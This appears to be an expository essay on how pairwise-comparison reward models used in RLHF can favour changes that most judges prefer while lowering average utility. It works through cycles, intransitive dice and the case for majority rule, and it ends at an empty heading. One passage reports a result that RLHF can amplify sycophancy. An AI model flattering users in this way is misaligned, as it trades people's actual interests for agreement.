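# Non-transitive preferences in learned reward models: how each option can beat the last while average utility falls

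## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and average utility

A reward model is a learned function that scores each possible output of an AI system with a single number for how good it is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. The chatbot produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from human judgement, mostly from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer learns which answer the judge prefers, but not how much the difference matters to the judge. So a developer can replace one answer, or a whole chatbot, with another that most people prefer and still leave people worse off on average.

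### Why developers ask for comparisons

If a developer instead asked judges to mark each item out of ten, two judges who thought equally well of an item could give it a 7 and a 5, and a single judge's marks might drift over an afternoon. Comparisons avoid this problem because judges don't have to use a scale. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the method in 1927. It assumes that people are more reliable when they compare two items than when they evaluate each one alone, as *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) states.

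*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern AI training. Judges watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically within five seconds. The researchers used 900 such choices, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no ready-made reward formula. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On the robotics tasks, comparisons were also easier to learn from, probably because the size of the true rewards varied so much. On the video games, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

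Later studies support the claim about consistency. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings. The experts' agreement, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, ran a much smaller test in which eight people judged how well captions fit images. Any two raters agreed on 90 to 95% of comparisons and on 85% of the orderings implied by their ratings, though some comparisons were easy because they paired a very good caption with a very bad one. Each comparison was less than a second faster than a rating.

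Pairwise comparisons lose the scale that ratings provide. Zhao and colleagues point out that comparisons give a ranking in arbitrary units, and they had to use the ratings to anchor it. Some developers ask how strong a preference is but leave the answer out of their main results. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, annotators could call an answer "much better" or "slightly better", but the headline figure (wins plus half the ties, divided by all comparisons) counts both as one win. Cohere found that using the full scale did not change its ranking of models. That is reassuring for that evaluation, but two grades of "better" cannot show that one difference is a hundred times as important as another.

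Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, say that richer feedback has been avoided because of concerns about noise, calibration and mental effort. When they asked labelers how much they would pay to get the better answer, the labelers reported that this took only about 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing an answer.

### Utility, win probability and cycles

An alternative is anything that judges compare, either a single answer or a policy, which is the rule a chatbot uses to produce its answers. Utility is a number that measures how good an alternative is for one person. Differences in utility are meaningful, so a rise from 4 to 6 matters twice as much as a rise from 6 to 7. Average utility is the mean of an alternative's utility over all users or, for a random outcome, over its possible results.

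Averaging utility over people assumes that one person's unit of utility is comparable with another's, which economists have long disputed. Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit and divide each labeler's figures by the spread of those figures. This is a convention, and someone who rejects all such conventions will not find average utility meaningful.

The win probability of one alternative against another is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers it. One alternative beats another when this probability exceeds one half. The outcome of a comparison varies partly because judges differ and partly because the same judge does not always choose the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 74% of the cases where they had first called one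 response much better and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

"Taller than" is a transitive relation because if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. If one answer beats another when most judges prefer it, "beats" need not be transitive, even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three judges prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A loop like this, in which each answer beats the next and the last beats the first, is called a cycle, or Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it.

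### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each alternative a score r and takes the win probability to be

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where "beats" means winning one comparison. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Only differences count, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing.

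Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. In practice they minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))). If two out of three judges prefer b to a, and p is the model's probability that b wins, the probability of those three choices is p × p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3. The formula then gives r(b) − r(a) = ln 2, or about 0.69. For a chatbot, a neural network computes the scores from the question and the answer, so it can also score answers that no judge has read.

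The fitted gap of 0.69 measures how lopsided the vote was. It would grow if all three judges were slightly happier with b, but would stay at 0.69 if two were slightly happier and one were ruined. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost identical, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

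The model also rules out cycles, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Fitting still returns scores when the judges' choices form a cycle. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, among the win probabilities that some set of scores can produce, fitting finds those closest to the real ones in a precise statistical sense. With enough data and no limits on the scores, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by their average win probability, known as the Borda count.

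### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure that puts these scores to work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Contractors wrote model answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them.
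2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the system's answers to the same request. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model to the pairs.
3. The system answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the system towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the result of step 1.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large share of the system's answers from one kind to another. A slight error in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. Developers can also repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting comparisons on the newest system and using them to train the next one. This repetition can turn a single winning change into a sequence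 of them.

OpenAI also judged the result mainly by comparisons. Its labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave the researchers some check on the win rates.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. RLHF is now used largely for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and on which people's preferences can reasonably differ.

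### Hidden context

Judges often don't share an opinion, although the standard reading of the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreement as noise around one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions. In one public dataset from Anthropic, for example, some judges picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. If a developer pools the two sets of choices, the reward model receives no information about which criterion the judge used for each choice.

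The main example is a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the reward model gives information about the grant a low score and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most students gain a little because they no longer skip a paragraph they don't need, but poorer students lose advice that would have shown them how to afford college.

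In the formal version of the example, 80% of users have high incomes. If each of them gains 1 unit of utility when the information is left out and each of the others loses 20, leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons but lowers average utility by 3.2 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2). The pooled data don't show that the 20% who disagree are the poorer students. If the company had recorded its customers' incomes, it could have fitted separate scores for the two groups.

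Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, saw a version of this problem. They report that their labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time and that, to save money, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. They add that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target for text that affects a minority disproportionately. Average utility is also open to dispute as a target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

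### Counting winners and adding up gains

All of this comes down to a piece of arithmetic that needs only two options and three users.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option b | 11 | 11 | 5 | 9 |

Users 1 and 2 prefer b, so b beats a with a win probability of two thirds. Average utility nevertheless falls from 10 to 9, because users 1 and 2 gain only 1 each while user 3 loses 5. If user 3 instead got 9 from b, average utility would rise from 10 to about 10.3, but all three users would make the same choices. The comparison data would therefore be the same, as would the fitted score gap of 0.69.

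Whether b beats a depends on how many people gain, while the change in average utility also depends on how much each person gains or loses. If a share p of users gain g on average from a switch from a to b, and the rest lose l on average, average utility changes by p × g − (1 − p) × l. It falls whenever l is more than p/(1 − p) times g. With a two-thirds majority for b, the average loss must be more than twice the average gain for average utility to fall, and with a 90% majority it must be more than nine times the gain.

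Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the order comes out right if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every alternative. The Pell Grant case does not meet that condition, because income matters a great deal for one piece of content and hardly at all for most others.

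The problem can also arise when no people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum describe a single developer comparing two models on three requests. The first model corrects a critical medical error on one request, an improvement worth 100, while the second is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall.

All the preferences in the table are transitive, so they contain no cycles, and b would be the worse option on average even without a third option. Cycles are a separate failure that can occur with or without a fall in average utility.

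Constructed examples can show that average utility may fall over a series of changes even when each change beats the version before it. Theorems can show how long such a series can run and how far average utility can fall under stated assumptions. Experiments can show whether human judges, AI judges and trained models produce this pattern under controlled conditions. Observation of released systems can show which models beat which others, but not whether users are better off unless there is also some measure of utility.

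## Constructed sequences in which every step wins and average utility falls

One change can win two thirds of comparisons and still lower average utility. If a developer keeps making such changes, each option beats the one before it while average utility keeps falling. Three small examples show how this happens, two with three users and one with a single person facing chance. In each example, option 0 is the starting point and has a utility of 0, so a negative utility means worse than at the start. Each user always picks the option with the higher utility for them.

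### A different user loses at each step

In the rotating example, the users take turns bearing the loss.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Option 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2/3 |
| Option 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each step takes 3 units from one user and gives 1 unit to each of the other two. User 1 loses units in the move to option 1, user 2 in the move to option 2, and user 3 in the move to option 3. Each new option therefore wins two votes out of three against its predecessor, while average utility falls by a third of a unit. After three steps, each user has gained 1 unit twice and lost 3 units once, so all three are at −1 and prefer option 0 to option 3.

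Four options make six pairs, only three of which are steps in the sequence. This table gives the probability that the option in each row beats the option in each column.

| | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Option 1 | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Option 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |
| Option 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |

The first three options form a cycle: option 1 beats option 0, option 2 beats option 1, and option 0 beats option 2. Options 1, 2 and 3 form another. Yet each user has a consistent ranking. User 1 ranks the options 0, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst; user 2 ranks them 1, 0, 3, 2; and user 3 ranks them 2, 1, 0, 3.

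A developer who compares each version only with the previous one sees three clear wins and no sign of a problem. Comparing option 3 with option 0 would reveal the problem, because option 0 would win every vote. Comparing option 2 with option 0 would also have helped, since option 0 wins by two votes to one.

Option 3 is option 0 with one unit taken from everybody. The developer can repeat the same three steps to bring everyone to −2, then −3, and so on. The same can happen with larger majorities. Suppose there are 100 users, and each step takes 100 units from one user and gives the other 99 users 1 unit each. Every step wins 99% of comparisons. After 100 steps, with a different user taking the loss each time, each user has gained 99 units and lost 100.

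Voting theorists have long known that this can happen. *Paradoxes of Voting* (Fishburn, 1974) describes elections in which a series of majority votes picks a winner that every voter likes less than some other candidate. Fishburn's computer simulations suggested that extreme forms of these paradoxes are very unlikely in practice. But the simulations used randomly generated preferences, whereas a developer adopts each new version because it beats the last one, so it isn't clear how far his finding applies to that process.

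### The same user loses at every step

In the fixed-minority example, option k gives users 1 and 2 a utility of k each and gives user 3 a utility of −3k.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1/3 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2/3 |
| Option 3 | 3 | 3 | −9 | −1 |

The average utilities and the win probabilities from one step to the next are the same as in the rotating example. But here every later option beats every earlier one, with probability two thirds in all six pairs. Users 1 and 2 form a majority and both rank the options 3, 2, 1, 0, so the "beats" relation follows their ranking. This relation is transitive and reverses the ranking by average utility.

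This makes the decline harder to detect. Bringing back option 0 at the end doesn't help, because it loses to option 3 by two votes to one. No other comparison among these options would reveal a problem either.

The Pell Grant chatbot would follow this pattern if the company kept cutting material that only its poorer customers need. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) contains a one-step version in which 70% of users barely prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The standard method of fitting a reward model picks the majority's option no matter how strong the minority's preference becomes, so the overall harm to the population has no upper limit.

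### Ignoring strength of preference and running in a circle

In both examples, the votes fail to reflect how much each user gains or loses. Only the rotating example contains a cycle.

A cycle can also occur without any fall in average utility. If each judge in the earlier cycle of three judges and three answers values their favourite answer at 2, the next at 1 and the last at 0, every answer has an average utility of 1. A developer who always switches to an answer that beats the current one will then cycle forever with no change in average utility. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a population of this kind, with three types of annotator in varying proportions, each with its own strict ranking. If the three types have the same rankings as the three judges, the pooled choices form a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the population.

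A cycle can't lower average utility at every step, because it ends where it began. In the rotating example, the moves from option 0 to option 1 and from option 1 to option 2 each lower the average by a third, and the winning move from option 2 back to option 0 raises it by two thirds. A sequence in which the average falls at every step therefore can't repeat an option. The average falls in such a sequence because the comparisons ignore strength of preference.

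A series of winning steps can leave everyone worse off only if the options contain a cycle. If "beats" were transitive, the last option would also beat the first, so at least some users would prefer it.

### One person facing chance

A chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so a policy is a kind of lottery over answers. A judge comparing two policies usually sees one answer from each. Suppose there is only one user, and option k gives a result worth k with probability 0.6 and −3k with probability 0.4.

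| | Result with probability 0.6 | Result with probability 0.4 | Average utility | Win probability against the previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Option 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Option 2 | 2 | −6 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Option 3 | 3 | −9 | −1.8 | 0.6 |

The average for option k is 0.6 × k − 0.4 × 3k = −0.6k. Suppose the two options' results are drawn independently. The newer option wins exactly when its draw is good, which happens 60% of the time, because its good result is better than anything the older option can produce and its bad result is worse. The same is true of any later option against any earlier one, so there is no cycle.

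In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Samuelson examined the rule that these comparisons follow, which is to choose whichever option "will more probably leave you better off". He wrote it in response to a colleague who refused to bet on one coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but offered to take 100 such bets because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson calculated that the chance of avoiding a loss over 100 tosses was indeed above 99%. But he replied that a person who maximises expected utility must weigh the size of each possible outcome as well as the probability of a gain.

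He had two complaints about the rule. It would have people accept a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49, which few would take. It can also produce cycles, even for one person. Samuelson described his example in words, but it is easy to put numbers to it:

- Gamble Z loses 1 with probability 0.51 and gains 10 with probability 0.49, so its average is 4.39.
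- Y is the decision not to gamble, and its average is 0.
- Gamble X gains 1 with probability 0.51 and loses 10 with probability 0.49, so its average is −4.39.

Y beats Z with probability 0.51, and X beats Y with probability 0.51, so a person who follows the rule moves from Z to Y to X while the average falls by 4.39 each time. Yet Z beats X with probability 0.74, because X beats Z only when X has its small gain and Z has its small loss, which happens with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. So one person choosing between options with random outcomes can follow a sequence in which every step wins, the average falls, and the preferences form a cycle, much as they do with the three users in the rotating example.

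The rule has defenders. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, study voters who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome. They note that such preferences can be intransitive but have an appealing interpretation, in which the voter picks the lottery less likely to cause regret once the results are known. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, review the philosophical and economic arguments against cyclical choice and conclude that intransitive choices can be justified.

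These defences apply to someone who chooses between lotteries and cares most about avoiding regret. A judge who reads two answers only picks the better one, and never decides whether a 60% chance of a slight improvement is worth a 40% chance of something much worse. A 60% win rate for the answers is therefore no evidence that the judge would choose the policy. If the numbers in the table are utilities in Samuelson's sense, a person who maximises expected utility and understands the odds would refuse every option after option 0.

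The gap can be much wider than in the table. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers that agree with the user can have a lower average reward than other answers, even when they beat them with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This happens when a small share of the agreeing answers is bad enough to outweigh the rest.

### When gains are common and losses are large

In all of these sequences, gains are more common than losses, but losses are larger. With a two-thirds majority, average utility falls if each loss is more than twice the gain, and in both examples with three users it is three times the gain. When the win probability is 0.6, the loss need only be more than one and a half times the gain.

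If the sizes of the gains and losses are swapped, so that users 1 and 2 each gain 3 units at every step and user 3 loses 1, average utility rises instead of falling.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5/3 |
| Option 2 | 6 | 6 | −2 | 10/3 |
| Option 3 | 9 | 9 | −3 | 5 |

Each user ranks the four options as in the fixed-minority example, so the votes on every pair are the same. At every step, one developer lowers average utility by a third and another raises it by five thirds, but both receive identical data. Collecting more votes doesn't distinguish the two cases, and neither does recording who cast them, since user 3's complete ranking is the same in both. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when someone always picks the better option, their choices don't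 show whether they prefer it strongly or only slightly.

If people sometimes choose inconsistently, their choices reveal something about how strong their preferences are, provided the developer asks the same person more than once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this kind of repeated questioning and notes that real data can fall far short of what is needed. Its example is a set of 240,000 votes from January 2024 that came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

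In the rotating example, a developer can tell from the votes that average utility has fallen, but only by comparing the first option with the last. Everyone prefers option 0 to option 3, so average utility must be lower at option 3, whatever the individual utilities are.

If gains and losses are the same size, every step that wins a majority raises average utility. When a share p of users gain d and everyone else loses d, the average changes by (2p − 1) × d, which is positive whenever p is above one half. If each loss in the rotating example were 1 unit instead of 3, every user would gain 1 unit over three steps.

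This also works when gains and losses differ in size, as long as the differences in utility between two options are spread symmetrically around their average. At least half of the differences are then at or below the average, so an option that wins more than half of the time must have a positive average difference. If this holds for every pair, one option beats another only when its average utility is higher, so "beats" is also transitive and there are no cycles.

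This explains why, in a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, comparisons give the right order when hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every option. Even if the variation is lopsided, with a few very high values and many slightly low ones, the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, because either draw is equally likely to be the larger one. The theorem doesn't apply to the fixed-minority example, because each user's utility for one option is closely tied to their utility for the next, and the variation grows from option to option.

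### Smaller steps and bounded utilities

Although the losses in these examples grow without limit, similar sequences are possible even if a chatbot can do only limited harm to a user. The votes depend only on which option is better for each user, so the steps can be as small as one likes.

In the fixed-minority example, replacing k with 1 − 1/2ᵏ (0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on) keeps the utilities of users 1 and 2 below 1 and user 3's utility above −3. The votes stay the same, and the sequence can continue forever, with the average falling towards −1/3. The same replacement works for the person facing chance, whose average then falls towards −0.6.

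In the rotating example, halving the step size at every step would break the unanimous preference for option 0 over option 3. User 3 would gain 1, gain 0.5 and then lose 0.75, ending at 0.75 and preferring option 3. Halving the steps only after each full round of three avoids this. Everyone then loses 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 1/4 in the third, so all three users' utilities approach −2 and stay between −3 and 2.

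In these versions the total loss is modest because the steps shrink so quickly. But Gölz and colleagues construct an infinite sequence for three users in which utilities stay between 0 and 1 and the average approaches 0. All three users begin at 1/3. At each step, the best-off user drops to 0, and the other two each gain slightly less than half of what that user lost. For one setting of the model, the utilities go from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0, 0.49, 0.49) and then to (0.21, 0, 0.70), and the average falls from 0.333 to 0.325 to 0.305. Every option beats its predecessor, even though the users in this construction choose with some randomness.

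### Can different people's utilities be added?

In the examples with three users, the claim that average utility falls depends on comparing one person's units with another's, which is disputed. Much of modern economics uses only the order in which each person ranks the options, and doesn't measure how much better one is than another. On that view, anyone may multiply one user's whole column by any positive number, because this doesn't change the user's preferences.

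The fixed-minority example is vulnerable to this objection. Multiplying the columns of users 1 and 2 by 3 and dividing user 3's column by 3 gives exactly the table in which the average rises by five thirds at each step. For someone who rejects comparisons between people, the falling and rising sequences are the same sequence in different units. Even a modest rescaling can stop the fall, because the average falls only if a unit for user 3 counts for more than two thirds of a unit for each of the others.

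The rotating example still holds despite this objection, because option 3 is worse than option 0 for everyone, so the average is lower at the end whatever positive numbers multiply the columns. But the average may not fall at every step. If a unit for user 1 counted ten times as much as a unit for anyone else, moving from option 1 to option 2 would raise the total by 8, because user 1 would gain 10, user 2 would lose 3 and user 3 would gain 1.

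A developer who keeps replacing the current version with whatever beats it, without comparing the new version to earlier ones, can end up violating a principle that nearly everybody accepts. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin call it the consensus principle: if everyone agrees that candidate A is better than candidate B, B should not be elected. They say that any voting method that is "even vaguely reasonable" satisfies it.

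One compromise is to put all users on the same scale. Each user's favourite option gets 1, their least favourite gets 0, and the rest keep their relative positions in between. This gives the following averages.

| | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating example | 2/3 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Fixed-minority example | 1/3 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 2/3 |

Average utility still falls at every step in the rotating example, because each user's utilities already spanned 3 units from worst to best. In the fixed-minority example, it now rises at every step. It would also rise there under Whitfill and Slocum's convention, which divides each person's figures by their spread, if the spread were calculated from these four options alone. So if a developer measures strength of preference to protect a minority, rescaling the answers could remove the difference in strength that matters.

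Rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. This is plainly untrue in the Pell Grant example, where poorer students have far more to lose. But that is a judgement about people's lives, and the votes neither support nor contradict it.

The objection does not apply when the three columns are three requests from the same person, as in Whitfill and Slocum's medical error example, because that person can weigh all the gains and losses against each other. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which one strategy, which the paper calls a "compromise candidate", is never the best on any single query and has a total utility of 2 − 2α + β. A second strategy has a total utility of 2 and does better in comparisons, so comparisons favour the worse strategy whenever β is more than twice α.

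### The case for the majority

Many people would see nothing wrong with the fixed-minority example. Two out of three users prefer option 3 to every other option, there is no cycle, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the votes. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who observed in 1989 that supporters of majority rule usually consider majority support sufficient, not just necessary, for passing a law. By that standard, the sequence improves at every step.

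This view has practical advantages. A majority vote doesn't require weighing one person's gains against another's losses. Voters choosing between only two options also have no reason to misreport which one they prefer, but they would have reason to exaggerate if they had to say how much the choice matters to them.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates a population in which two out of every five people rank three options R, G, B and the other three rank them B, R, G. Standard RLHF almost always chooses R, which the paper treats as a failure because most people put B first. Yet if each person's first choice is worth 2, the second 1 and the last 0, R has a total utility of 7 for every five people and B has 6. Someone who wants to maximise average utility would therefore count the choice of R as a success, at least if the utilities are evenly spaced like this.

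A more cautious defence of majority rule is that nobody is always on the losing side. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that majorities and minorities usually change with the issue, which may make majority rule less of a problem as a political institution. If so, the fixed-minority example is the worrying exception, because user 3 loses every time. But taking turns works only if each person's occasional losses are smaller than their gains in between. In the rotating example, everyone is in the majority twice and in the minority once, and everyone ends up worse off.

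Strength of preference can also matter when each voter weighs only their own gains and losses, without any comparison between people. In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, voters are arranged on a line from left to right, and a series of majority votes leads to the option in the middle. Suppose that option is worth 0.01 to nearly everyone, while the option at a voter's own end is worth 1 and the one at the far end is worth 0. A coin toss between the two ends is then worth 0.5 to each of these voters, so everyone prefers the toss except the voter whose favourite is the middle option.

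No such argument works against option 3 in the fixed-minority example. Users 1 and 2 like that option best, so any other option, or any lottery among the options, would make them worse off. A critic has to claim that user 3's loss of 9 outweighs the gains of 3 each for users 1 and 2, and a consistent majoritarian can disagree.

Gölz and colleagues use average utility as their measure, but they call a high average "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning an AI system with a varied population. A majoritarian would deny that it is necessary. It may not be sufficient because user 3 also loses at every step in the table where the average rises from 0 to 5.

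## Theorems on cycles and on where a series of majority choices can lead

Condorcet's cycle of three judges and three answers extends to any number of options. With n users and n options, user 1 ranks the options 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, from best to worst. User 2 starts from option 2 and puts option 1 last, user 3 starts from option 3 and puts options 1 and 2 last, and the other users continue the pattern. Everyone except user 2 ranks option 1 above option 2. Each neighbouring pair, including option n and option 1, has exactly one such dissenter, so each option beats the next with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 90% with ten options.

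In a loop of n options, users with consistent rankings cannot give every win more than (n − 1)/n of their votes. A user who agreed with every win would prefer option 1 to option 2, option 2 to option 3, and eventually option n to option 1, which no ranking allows. Each user therefore disagrees with at least one of the n wins, so at least 1/n of the users must disagree with the same win. Usiskin (1964) gives this limit in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* and calls it very easy to prove.

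So a developer who accepts only changes that win at least 90% of comparisons can still go round in a circle, but the circle must contain at least ten options. The same counting limits how quickly a series of such changes can leave every user worse off. Each user has to lose at some step, and each step makes at most 10% of users lose, so it takes at least ten steps. With two-thirds majorities it takes at least three, which is the number of steps in the rotating example.

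### Cycles among independent draws

When judges compare two chatbots by reading one answer from each, a cycle can arise even if all judges agree about every answer. The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła showed in 1959 that three independent random quantities can form such a cycle, in which each beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability above one half. Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, point out that the original note was short and didn't mention dice, although dice are now the usual illustration.

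*On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives an example with three-sided dice. Die A has the faces 1, 5 and 9, die B has 2, 6 and 7, and die C has 3, 4 and 8. B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with probability 5/9. All three dice average 5, so the cycle doesn't depend on differences in averages. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) contains a geometric version, again with equal averages, where the win probabilities are 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256. It also contains a cycle with win probabilities of 27/64, 28/64 and 29/64. These are below one half because draws are common, but in each pairing one quantity still wins more often than it loses. Judges who may call a tie can produce this weaker kind of cycle.

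The averages can also fall along part of a cycle. The statistician Bradley Efron invented a set of four dice that Martin Gardner made famous in 1970. In this table, each die beats the one above it with probability 2/3, and the top die beats the bottom one.

| Die | Faces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 |

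Suppose a developer switches from C to D and then from D to A. Each new option wins two thirds of comparisons against the one it replaces, but average utility falls from 3.33 to 2.67. Two more majority-backed switches, to B and then back to C, return the average to 3.33.

Independent quantities can't match the majorities that voters can produce. If n of them form a cycle, the smallest win probability in the cycle is at most

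1 − 1/(4 cos²(π/(n + 2))).

| Number of options in the cycle | Limit for voters | Limit for independent quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |
| Very many | approaches 1 | approaches 0.75 |

Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, traces the history of the result. Trybuła found the limit for three quantities in 1961 and gave the general limit implicitly in 1965. Bogdanov published the formula in Russian in 2010, and Komisarski confirmed it by a different, geometric method in 2021. Rooney adds that for every rational probability above one half and up to the limit, there is a cycle of dice in which each die beats the next with that probability.

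The limit of 0.75 has a short proof. Let H be the option in the cycle with the highest median, and let X be the option that has to beat it. X's median is no higher than H's, so X comes out at or below H's median at least half of the time. H comes out at or above its own median at least half of the time. The draws are independent, so both happen together at least a quarter of the time, and X doesn't beat H when they do. X therefore beats H at most three quarters of the time.

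This argument fails for voters because one user's utilities for two options needn't be independent. In the n rotated rankings, the user who puts option 2 first also puts option 1 last, and is the only one who opposes option 1's win over option 2. A different user opposes the next win, and independent draws can't divide the opposition this way.

Trybuła found that three quantities can have win probabilities x, y and z, where x is the smallest and y and z are at least one half, if and only if x + yz is at most 1. If all three equal w, then w + w² can't exceed 1, so w is at most 0.618. Samuelson's three gambles reach this limit if the likelier result of gambles X and Z has a probability p of about 0.618 instead of 0.51. Y beats Z and X beats Y with probability p, while Z beats X with probability 1 − p², and all three are equal at that value of p. The average still falls from 3.2 for Z to 0 for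 Y and −3.2 for X.

The condition is strict. Three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 all exceed one half 12.5% of the time, but Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that only 1.1% of random triples are above one half and can also come from independent quantities. A developer could use the condition as a rough test. If three chatbots beat each other in a circle on one request, and all three win rates are reliably above 0.618, then judges who share a single scoring of the answers can't explain the cycle. The test doesn't work on results pooled over many requests, because different requests can act like different voters, which raises the limit to two thirds.

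### Preferring whatever is more likely to turn out better

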